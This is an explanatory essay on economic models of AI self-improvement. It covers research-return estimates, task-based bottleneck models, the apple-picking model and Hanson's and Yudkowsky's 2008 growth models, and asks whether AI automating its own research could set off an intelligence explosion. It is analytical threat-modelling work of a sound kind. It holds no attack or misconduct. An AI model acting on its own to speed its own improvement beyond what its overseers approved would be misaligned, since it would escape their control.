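| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 9.9 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 53.5 | 10 | 5.4 |

In the last column, the equation reaches infinity before the end of the seventh month. But the early rounds look similar in every column, so someone who observed only two doublings would struggle to tell a fizzle from an explosion. A fizzle can also be fast. With r at 0.7, software still improves 32-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to a year's progress by the best AI systems, including the gains from hardware.

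The starting pace of one doubling a month is their rough guess. They estimate that a doubling takes about six months with human researchers, and expect the sudden arrival of a very large AI workforce to cut that to one or two months. The size of that workforce sets the pace of the first round, while r determines whether later rounds take more or less time.

With r at 1.3, the tenth doubling takes about a week, but current training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a factor of ten for making the model more powerful. Other improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. But if training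 runs have a minimum length, as Ord expects of every such loop, the later doublings in the last column could not happen as fast as the table shows.

### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson estimated r from how quickly software improved in the past and how quickly the number of people working on it grew.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
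| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. The last comes from dividing the median algorithm's yearly efficiency gain, 28 per cent, by the roughly 7 per cent growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees. They tell readers to be especially sceptical of this last estimate.

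Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out other gains that multiply with it, such as better post-training and models that run faster, and counting these might double r. It also leaves out new abilities, which might double r again. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4 for r. They lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and without that growth the same work might have achieved less.

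The final range includes both a clear fizzle and a strong explosion, and its position depends more on the adjustments than on the data. Eth and Davidson's r also covers more than λ/β. They count a doubling of software whenever an improvement adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would, so r already includes some of the effect of greater capability. Cunningham and colleagues put that effect into ε_R and ε_C, so multiplying r by these two factors would count part of it twice.

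*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. Its central estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, while the other two intervals extend well below 1. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because fields borrow from one another. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on image recognition.

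Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates imply that research effort and software efficiency both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 0.96. They attribute about two thirds of research effort to computing power. If computing power stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew, their formula would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value, putting them all below 1. The cut depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which past data do not settle.

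Even with a reliable value of r, we could not tell how quickly progress accelerates, because that depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. The chess data and most of the experiments with teams of AI agents gave a λ of about 0.5 or less. If λ is 0.5 and r stays the same, β is 0.36 and each doubling takes 91 per cent as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration then takes about 44 months and 24 doublings. That would be a 17-million-fold improvement in software, compared with a few hundredfold in the original calculation, and software might well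 reach some limit first.

### How close current AI is to the threshold

Humans still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also applied the full condition to current AI. They estimated the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They took both to be tripling each year, which gives r = 1. This method assumes steady growth, and for the chess program Stockfish it gave an estimate almost three times the fitted value.

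For the response of capability to software, they used their slope of 6.5 ECI points per log unit of training compute, assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute. The condition then becomes

1 × ε_R × 6.5 > 1

so ε_R must exceed about 0.15. In other words, one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have to become 15 per cent more productive when the company switched from one to the other.

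Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on ε_R, so they made a rough comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three factors then gives 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

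Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They are least certain about how capability affects the pace of algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result depends heavily on how fast software improves. Tripling every year is near the bottom of the published estimates, which include central figures of sixfold and tenfold a year. The first row of the table shows the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and the other two rows apply their formula to the higher estimates.

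| Growth of software efficiency per year | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points | Product, given a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | about 15 per cent | 12-fold | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | about 9 per cent | 4.5-fold | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | about 7 per cent | 3.2-fold | 1.18 |

(The percentages are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.154 compounds to almost 17 per cent over a full point, and so to nearly 12-fold over 16 points.)

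The reported gain falls just short of the threshold if software efficiency grows sixfold a year, and passes it at tenfold growth. But these faster rates do not fit well with a slope of 6.5. At that slope, tripling software efficiency adds about 7 ECI points a year and a fourfold rise in training compute adds another 9. The total of 16 is close to the recent rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured. Tenfold software growth would add 15 points instead of 7, bringing the total to 24, which is too far above the measured rate unless training compute has barely grown.

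Faster software growth is easier to reconcile with a lower slope. With the slope of about 4 from the Llama models, training compute accounts for between 5 and 6 of the 16 points. Software has to grow about 13-fold a year to supply the other 10, and the product comes to about 0.8. The formula depends on how many points software adds each year, however one divides them between the slope and the growth of A. If software had supplied all 16, the product would be about 1.3. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress therefore moves the estimate toward the threshold.

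Faster growth in research effort instead lowers the products in the table. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies much faster growth in effort than they assumed. They kept the older figure because they did not know how much of total spending the change affected. If effort now grows fivefold a year, all the products in the table fall by about a third, and even tenfold software growth leaves the loop below 1.

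### Why the fourfold gain is probably too high

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey that Anthropic described in its system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and a METR survey of technical workers produced lower figures of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling of productivity spread over 16 points is only 4 per cent per point, which fails the test in every row of the table.

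It is also unclear what the respondents meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a literal reading, in which AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff worked four times as fast. The author, who works on AI safety, would radically shorten their AI timelines if that were true.

An average of individual gains can also exaggerate the gain for a project. Suppose half the staff work seven times as fast and the other half no faster, so the average speedup is fourfold. If a project needs the same amount of work from each group, one after the other, it finishes only 1.75 times as fast. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the post agreed that averages can mislead in this way, but doubted that this was the main reason for the smaller overall gain.

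Making staff faster also does not speed up the other inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They assume that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, so a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6. This gain works out to 3 per cent per ECI point, which lowers the product from 0.56 to 0.19.

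The 9 per cent figure could be too low, mainly because it is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on what the next point adds. In an earlier survey of 16 Anthropic staff, the average gain from Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.5-fold. Going from 2.5 to 4 is a rise of 59 per cent. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were less than three ECI points apart, the rise per point, taken at face value, would have passed the 15 per cent threshold. But individual answers in the earlier survey ranged from a 30 per cent gain to 700 per cent, so the difference between two such averages is weak evidence about the trend.

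### The same equation with a larger feedback term

In these models, self-improving AI differs from an ordinary product in how much each improvement adds to the research behind the next one. The combined response, ε_R × ε_C, measures this effect and can be compared across technologies.

| Technology | Percentage rise in research effort when the technology improves by 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| Consumer product on the quality ladder | 0 |
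| Tool that makes its developers 10 per cent more productive with each doubling | 0.14 |
| Current AI, if the fourfold gain applies only to labour | 0.19 |
| Current AI, if the fourfold gain applies to all research | 0.56 |
| AI that does all the research | about 1 to 2 |

The last row follows from another formula in Cunningham and colleagues, in which ε_R equals γ (how much capability is worth in extra copies) times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If that share reaches 100 per cent, their γ range of 0.15 to 0.3 gives a combined response of about 1 to 2. If experiments still take two thirds of the spending, the combined response is a third as large.

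The response needed for acceleration is 1/r, so it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If r is 2, a response of 0.5 is enough. Eth and Davidson put r at about 5 for graphics chips, which would lower the requirement to 0.2, though their figure may be an overestimate. If r is 0.7, progress slows over time even when an AI does all its own research, which is a response of 1.

Hanson was therefore right that economists could model a mind that improves itself without a new kind of equation, because Jones's 1995 equation is enough once R depends on A. The standard models that Yudkowsky criticised set this feedback to zero, which rules out acceleration if the human workforce is fixed and ideas get harder to find. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the feedback, and a single survey answer from Anthropic's staff is consistent with values as far apart as 0.19 and 0.56.

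## Why more copies may not replace a more capable mind

The equations so far describe research effort with a single number, R. A better AI raises R, and so does another copy of the old one. Economists call this counting in efficiency units. If one excellent researcher is worth a hundred beginners, then a hundred beginners can fully replace that researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Allowing for duplicated work raises the number needed but doesn't remove the implication. If λ is 0.5 and applies only to headcount, replacing the excellent researcher takes ten thousand beginners instead of a hundred. The exponent γ, which converts capability into extra copies, rests on the same assumption that enough copies can replace a more capable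 mind.

Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2008, when he wrote that in economists' models "we never pry open the black box". Tadepalli's version is more precise because it identifies the step that causes the problem, which is that the models add all researchers together before accounting for what any of them can do.

More copies can make up for lower ability when anyone can check the answer. If each student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain proof, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 3,000 students working separately will find it, and a proof checker can confirm it. More copies help less in deciding which experiment deserves months of computing, because nobody can quickly tell which of 3,000 proposals is the right one, and choosing among them takes judgement that the students lack.

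### Research as many tasks

Task models replace the single number with separate tasks and specify whether people or machines can do each one. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, people do each task until somebody automates it, and machines do it from then on. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined this with the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy. In the combined model, whatever is essential and hard to improve limits growth. They found that the same limit can prevent explosive growth when machines automate research.

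Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At σ = 0, nothing makes up for a neglected task, so the most neglected task limits output. At 1 or above, unlimited work on a single task is enough for unlimited output. Between 0 and 1, every task is essential, but a shortage reduces output less than it would at 0. Trammell and Korinek note that when inputs are strong complements, output growth eventually falls to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input.

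Tadepalli applies this to AI research. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. If r is the amount of work that goes into each task, research effort is

R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. This makes the inner exponent −0.64 and the outer one −1.56. A negative power turns large numbers into small ones, so well-staffed tasks hardly affect the average, which depends mostly on understaffed ones.

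Suppose that AI can do half of the tasks and that copies are unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the average altogether. The human researchers, L in number, all move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work as before. This doubles research effort, and the end of shortages in the automated half multiplies it by another 2^1.56, or about 3. Research rises about 6-fold in total, and further copies add nothing. In general the ceiling is

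L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula to show the factor by which research effort grows when the supply of AI labour is limited.

| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Efficiency units | AI can do 50 per cent of tasks | AI can do 90 per cent of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
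| 10 | 11 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

*GATE* calls running more copies the intensive margin and automating more tasks the extensive margin. When AI can do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times the human staff raises research by only 6 per cent. Keeping AI labour at 100 times the human staff but extending it to 90 per cent of the tasks raises research more than 12-fold. The gain from greater capability is also limited, as the top row shows. Ten units of AI labour and one of human labour can never do more than 11 units of research, and they practically reach that limit when AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks.

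Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly explains AI's effect on any field of research, from cancer treatment to software, by the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. In Tadepalli's model, σ sets the strength of bottlenecks, and the ceilings depend heavily on it. If σ is 0.3, the ceiling is 2.7 when AI can do 50 per cent of the tasks and 27 when it can do 90 per cent. If σ is 0.83, the top of the range in *GATE*, the ceilings are 59 and about 760,000.

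### Two conditions instead of one

In Tadepalli's model, better technology, A, acts on both margins. When A rises by 1 per cent, each unit of computing does η per cent more work on the tasks that AI can do, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. Putting both effects through Jones's research equation gives two returns:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

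With human staff and hardware fixed, acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1. In the long run, the smaller return determines the pace of improvement.

The efficiency return plays the same role as r in the fully automated loop, except that efficiency here refers to the cost of running a model, not training one. If only this return exceeds 1, a growing number of copies work on the tasks AI can already do, while people still do the rest. If only the capability return exceeds 1, a nearly fixed supply of AI labour is spread more and more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because without them the AI workforce does not grow while ideas keep getting harder to find.

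Aghion and colleagues stressed that explosive growth needs full automation. In Tadepalli's equations, AI never does quite everything, but progress can still accelerate if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

Modelling the research process in detail also makes capability matter more. When copies are plentiful, the elasticity of research effort with respect to α is 2.6 if AI can do half of the tasks and 23 if it can do 90 per cent. The elasticity rises with capability, as the stronger reading of Yudkowsky's "sharper" requires. But the bottlenecks that make it so high also give the self-improvement loop a second way to fail, because a high return on one margin can't compensate for a low return on the other. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's criticism of the models therefore has more to show before concluding that improvement will run away.

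### Estimating the two returns

Nobody can observe η, μ or A directly, but under steady growth each return equals a ratio of measurable growth rates. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of running efficiency by the growth of research staff. He bases the first rate mainly on the fall in the computing cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Corrected for cheaper hardware, efficiency on this measure rose about 3.2-fold a year among open models. Tadepalli gives that figure half the weight and splits the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency, which yields combined growth of 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The estimated return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two rates, 1.07.

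The weighting matters because 1.07 is close to the threshold. One of the three training estimates, at only 9 per cent a year, is the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to changes that help small and large machines alike. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights would raise the efficiency return to about 1.26.

To measure capability, Tadepalli needs the share of research tasks that AI can do, but no company has published this in enough detail. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. If AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, the automated share is the share of working hours spent on tasks up to that length. As horizons lengthen, the human share shrinks at a rate that depends on how many long tasks there are.

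Tadepalli assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, so the share of work in tasks longer than T falls by the same proportion each time T doubles. The fitted exponent, k, is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Horizons doubled every 131 days after 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. On these figures, software alone would cut the human-only share by about 69 per cent a year. Comparing this with the growth of research staff, and adjusting for σ, gives a capability return of 3.45.

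| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Simulations in which it exceeds 1 | 56 per cent | 85 per cent |

The intervals come from 200,000 simulations that draw each input from a range of plausible values. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceed 1. Only the return to efficiency falls short in 37 per cent, only the return to capability in 7 per cent, and both in another 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the chosen ranges as much as the evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, since efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

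The outcome of the simulations depends most on the rate of efficiency growth. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none explodes, while 85 per cent do in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all five other inputs. Growth in time horizons attracts far more attention, but speeding it up would hardly change the result.

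### The assumptions behind the estimates

Tadepalli fitted the Pareto tail to only 15 tasks, all of which take people longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but the best public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours, so the calculation depends on a part of the curve where the sample has no tasks. Fitting the tail to all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 while keeping the original k lowers the return to about 1.3. The condition still holds after either change alone, but making both lowers the return to about 0.5, which is too low to satisfy it.

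Tadepalli uses only the growth of the horizon, but the same fit also implies that AI, with a horizon of 27 hours, could already do about 94 per cent of research work, measured in hours. People still do much of the research at AI companies, so whether AI can take over a task must depend on more than the task's length. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and on METR's 16-point scale of messiness they average 3.2, with none above 8. Research is often messier. A task also counts as within the horizon if AI succeeds half the time, and that success rate may be of little use when failures are hard to spot.

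Tadepalli also borrows the value of σ, which nobody has estimated for AI research, from models that drew on evidence about machines and workers in the wider economy.

The efficiency-units assumption also still applies within each task. Tadepalli treats doing a task outstandingly well as equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost, so enough mediocre copies can still replace one excellent system at, say, choosing research directions. This is more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole, but it leaves out the sort of mind Yudkowsky was considering, one with better judgement than any person. In this model, such a mind only makes existing tasks cheaper.

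The model also leaves out experimental compute. Its computing power only runs AI researchers, so a shortage of machines for testing ideas can never slow them down. Tadepalli partly accounts for experimental compute by including it among past research inputs at one end of the range. With it included, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.8. This adjustment changes the estimated returns, but it still doesn't limit the number of experiments that a much larger AI workforce could run.

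### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists who expect AI to speed up growth only gradually often rely on the same mechanism, in which some tasks hold back the rest. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such limiting tasks weak links, and thinks the large gains will come only once machines do the vast majority of them.

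Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much this could matter. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is ½, infinite productivity in software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. If σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work that accounts for a third of output would raise total output by less than a fifth.

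These gains are much smaller than Tadepalli's ceilings, partly because in the formula everyone stays in their old job. In Tadepalli's model, people move from the automated tasks to the others, which changes the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3 and a third of the work automated, this raises the gain from about 19 per cent to 78 per cent. The rest of the difference comes from the value of σ and the share of work automated.

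In the past, better machines raised productivity mostly by taking on tasks that people had been doing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines improved at their actual pace, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. They obtained the automation rates by asking ChatGPT to judge lists of tasks year by year, which is a weak basis for the estimate. Even with a σ of 0.1, though, growth would have been at least 57 per cent lower.

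Jones and Tonetti also let machines automate the production of ideas, so that ideas and automation speed each other up. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business, annual growth rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even with machines improving this fast, the feedback takes about 40 years to overcome the weak links.

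This is weak evidence that a software explosion would be slow, because the model describes a whole economy. Its weak links include caring for patients and rewiring houses, and it sets β at 3, about three times the value that Chan and colleagues derived for AI. AI research has fewer physical tasks and may run out of weak links much sooner. But one or two could remain, and with σ well below 1, they would be enough to hold back the rest.

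### Picking the low apples

Tadepalli's tasks recur, so an AI that can do a task stays useful, but nobody can make the same discovery twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree.

Suppose a piece of software has 100 possible improvements, and an agent can find 30 of them. Each week the agent finds half of those still within its reach, while a person working alone finds 15 per cent of all the improvements that remain.

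| Total found after | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15 | 15 |
| 2 weeks | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| 3 weeks | 26.3 | 38.6 |
| 10 weeks | just under 30 | 80 |

An agent and a person look equally good for the first week. But two agents aren't as good as two people, because the second agent looks for the same easy improvements as the first. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a given optimisation problem, after which running them longer achieved little.

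A single number for technology cannot represent how much an agent can still improve a program. Two programs may run equally fast, one optimised by people and the other by agents, but an agent can still improve the first a good deal and the second hardly at all. The model therefore counts the remaining improvements within the agent's reach separately from those beyond it. An agent's measured ability also depends on who worked on the problem before.

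Early contributions by agents were mostly easy improvements. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training code of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, for a total improvement of roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. People have found bigger gains in a public contest, running since May 2024, to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. In October 2024 a new optimisation method called Muon cut the training time by 21 per cent. Two AI contributions to the contest cut it by about 1 per cent each.

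Agents have since reached much harder problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. This is consistent with the model, in which each new generation can reach harder problems than the last, but it makes the March estimates out of date. In the model, each generation brings a quick burst of progress, then diminishing returns until the next generation arrives. If releases are frequent, the bursts may blur into a smooth curve.

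Self-improvement works if picking apples makes the robots taller, and it continues as long as there are enough apples just above their current reach. It speeds up if an extra inch of reach yields enough apples to make the next generation more than an inch taller. A sparse stretch of the tree can stop it at any height. Cunningham and Shetty assume that robots are plentiful and pick every apple they can reach, so their model has no equivalent of Tadepalli's efficiency condition. They also leave out experimental compute and the possibility that human discoveries open up new low branches for the robots.

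### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Uneven ability can also make an acceleration start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that helps to improve only one of two processes needed to train a model. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that the two start out equal and AI improves only A₂. At first, a 1 per cent gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent. Once A₂ has doubled, the same gain raises A by only 0.33 per cent, and after a ninefold improvement by 0.1 per cent. If the feedback on A₂ began at 1.5, above the threshold of 1, it falls to 1 by the time A₂ has doubled, when overall efficiency has risen by just a third. Progress on A₂ then continues but no longer accelerates, unless AI learns to improve the other process. Anyone who assumed that the feedback would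 stay at 1.5 would have predicted an explosion.

An acceleration could also last but stay confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces goods and services. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, and it may be easier to improve, because much other work is harder to score than code and needs data that nobody has collected.

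Suppose each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent, but makes broad capability 0.3 per cent less responsive to further gains. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capability slows. An AI company could see its algorithms accelerate in the laboratory without a similar acceleration in what its products do for customers.

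Yudkowsky's argument about human evolution counts against such a clean division. If human abilities carried over so widely, the abilities that make an AI a better researcher may well carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this is possible. They also expect a narrow acceleration to extend well beyond algorithms to mathematics, most kinds of programming and other fields where answers are easy to check.

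## Expanding the hardware: early models, investment loops and compute limits

The conditions for acceleration in the last two sections apply when the amount of hardware is fixed. In practice, AI companies keep adding chips, and better AI can help design them, make them or earn the money to buy them. Hanson and Yudkowsky each built a simple model of growing hardware long before any machine could do research, and Yudkowsky compared the two models in December 2008.

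### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a message to a mailing list, announced the main result of the first model. Growth could easily become ten times as fast, while wages could fall as quickly as computer prices. In the full paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production function:

Y = G L^a K^b M^c

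Y is the economy's output, G is its general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. Hanson sets the exponents at a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 per cent. He chose diminishing returns to rule out faster-than-exponential growth.

Machine intelligence enters through the labour term:

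L = H + U

Hanson models an economy in which machines can replace human workers. A computer costs the same whether it serves as an ordinary computer or as a worker. Hanson takes Moore's Law as given, so this price halves every two years whatever else happens in the model. At first machine workers cost too much and nobody builds any. Once the price has fallen far enough, investors buy them until a machine worker earns the same as an ordinary computer. Human wages rise with output per person until investors start buying machine workers, then fall with computer prices, although people who own capital can still grow rich.

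With general technology improving by 1 per cent a year (g_G) and the human population growing by 1.5 per cent (g_H), the economy's growth rate is

before: (g_G + a g_H + c p) / (1 − b − c) = 4.3 per cent

after: (g_G + (a + c) p) / (1 − b − a − c) = 45 per cent

where p is 35 per cent, the continuous rate at which a price falls when it halves every two years. The economy doubles every 16 years before the change and every 18 months after it. If a, b and c are all a fifth higher, the new doubling time is less than six months.

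The tenfold jump comes partly from the numerator, which grows about fivefold because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too. The rest comes from the denominator, which halves because output can now buy workers, who produce more output. Trammell and Korinek would call this second effect self-replication. It contributes little without Moore's Law, because if P stopped falling, the second formula would give growth of only 4.3 per cent, the same as before machine intelligence.

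Growth in this version is fast but steady, because the machines do nothing to speed up improvements in computers. Yudkowsky criticised the paper for taking Moore's Law as given. Hanson replied that he had also modelled Moore's Law as a result of experience, in comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In that variant, general technology improves with total output so far, and computers get cheaper as people use more of them. Hanson set the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, with machines taking over the difference, then shortens the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and the economy accelerates without limit.

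In a variant of Hanson's model, growth becomes explosive if machines take over just 4 per cent of human labour's contribution. He used the steady version for his main results because he wanted them to be conservative. The variant is fragile, since such a small change in one exponent turns slow growth into an explosion, which is a good reason not to trust its timing.

Jobs that only people can do have a milder effect. If customers pay extra for human service, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the main version's doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. Hanson also modelled machines taking over one type of job after another. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22 per cent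 a year. He separately projected from the history of world growth that the switch to a doubling time of one or two years would come around 2025, but it has not happened.

### Yudkowsky's researchers on their own chips

In Yudkowsky's "Moore's Researchers" model, chip researchers run as software on the chips they design, so each improvement makes them think faster. The model has no wages, prices or factories. His summary in the 2008 debate uses the letter y for computing power in one equation and for its logarithm in the next. The model is easier to follow with a single variable, x, for the speed of computers relative to today's.

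With human researchers, Moore's Law is dx/dt = x. Time here runs in units long enough for x to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. If speed doubles every 18 months, one unit is 26 months. When the researchers themselves run x times as fast, they fit x units of work into each unit of calendar time, so

dx/dt = x²

x = 1 / (C − t)

Since x starts at 1, C is one unit, and computing speed becomes infinite after 26 months. Going from x to ex takes (1 − 1/e)/x units, so each e-fold rise takes 1/e (about 37 per cent) as long as the one before.

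| Speed of computers | Months, human researchers | Months, researchers on their own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 26 | 16.4 |
| 7.4 | 52 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 78 | 24.7 |
| 55 | 104 | 25.5 |

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky describes the first doubling as taking 18 months and the second as taking nine, which puts the singularity at 36 months. The equation gives a different date because it assumes the researchers move to faster chips continuously, while in his description they move only once per doubling.

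He did not expect real growth to follow the curve all the way up, and *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives an example of an obstacle. Suppose chip progress would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030 with human engineers. Software researchers would also need ten years of their own time to solve the problem, but if their chips were by then 256 times as fast as in 2008, those ten years would take two weeks of calendar time.

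The model's weak point is its first equation. Moore's Law was exponential in calendar time partly because the industry kept hiring more researchers, so a fixed team thinking for longer would not have kept up the pace. We can correct for this with Jones's figure of about 1/4 for idea difficulty in chips, which changes the equation to dx/dt = x^1.75. Each e-fold rise then takes 47 per cent as long as the last, instead of 37 per cent, and the singularity comes after 35 months instead of 26. Progress still accelerates, because doubling the researchers' speed more than offsets the growing difficulty of ideas.

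### What a chip company pays for

Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items found in even the simplest growth models. His most concrete objection, in the comments included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, was that a company such as Intel weighs a worker's speed, meaning hours per week, against salary and experience. It will hire someone who works fewer hours if that person knows more or costs less. He wrote that a model in which only speed matters "misses an awful lot".

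Hanson's trade-off is a fair description of how companies hire. It implies that doubling everyone's speed might less than double progress, since experience, equipment and factories matter too. If progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power s, then s is probably below 1. The equation becomes dx/dt = x^(1 − β + s), and growth still accelerates whenever s is greater than β. With β at 1/4, growth would slow down only if s were below 1/4. If s is 0.5, each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the last.

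Yudkowsky had proposed testing the strength of such loops by giving the researchers better computers and seeing how much faster they work. Chips six doublings ahead would make his software researchers 64 times as productive. He guessed that Intel's human engineers, given computers from ten years ahead, would shorten the 18-month doubling time by only a month or so.

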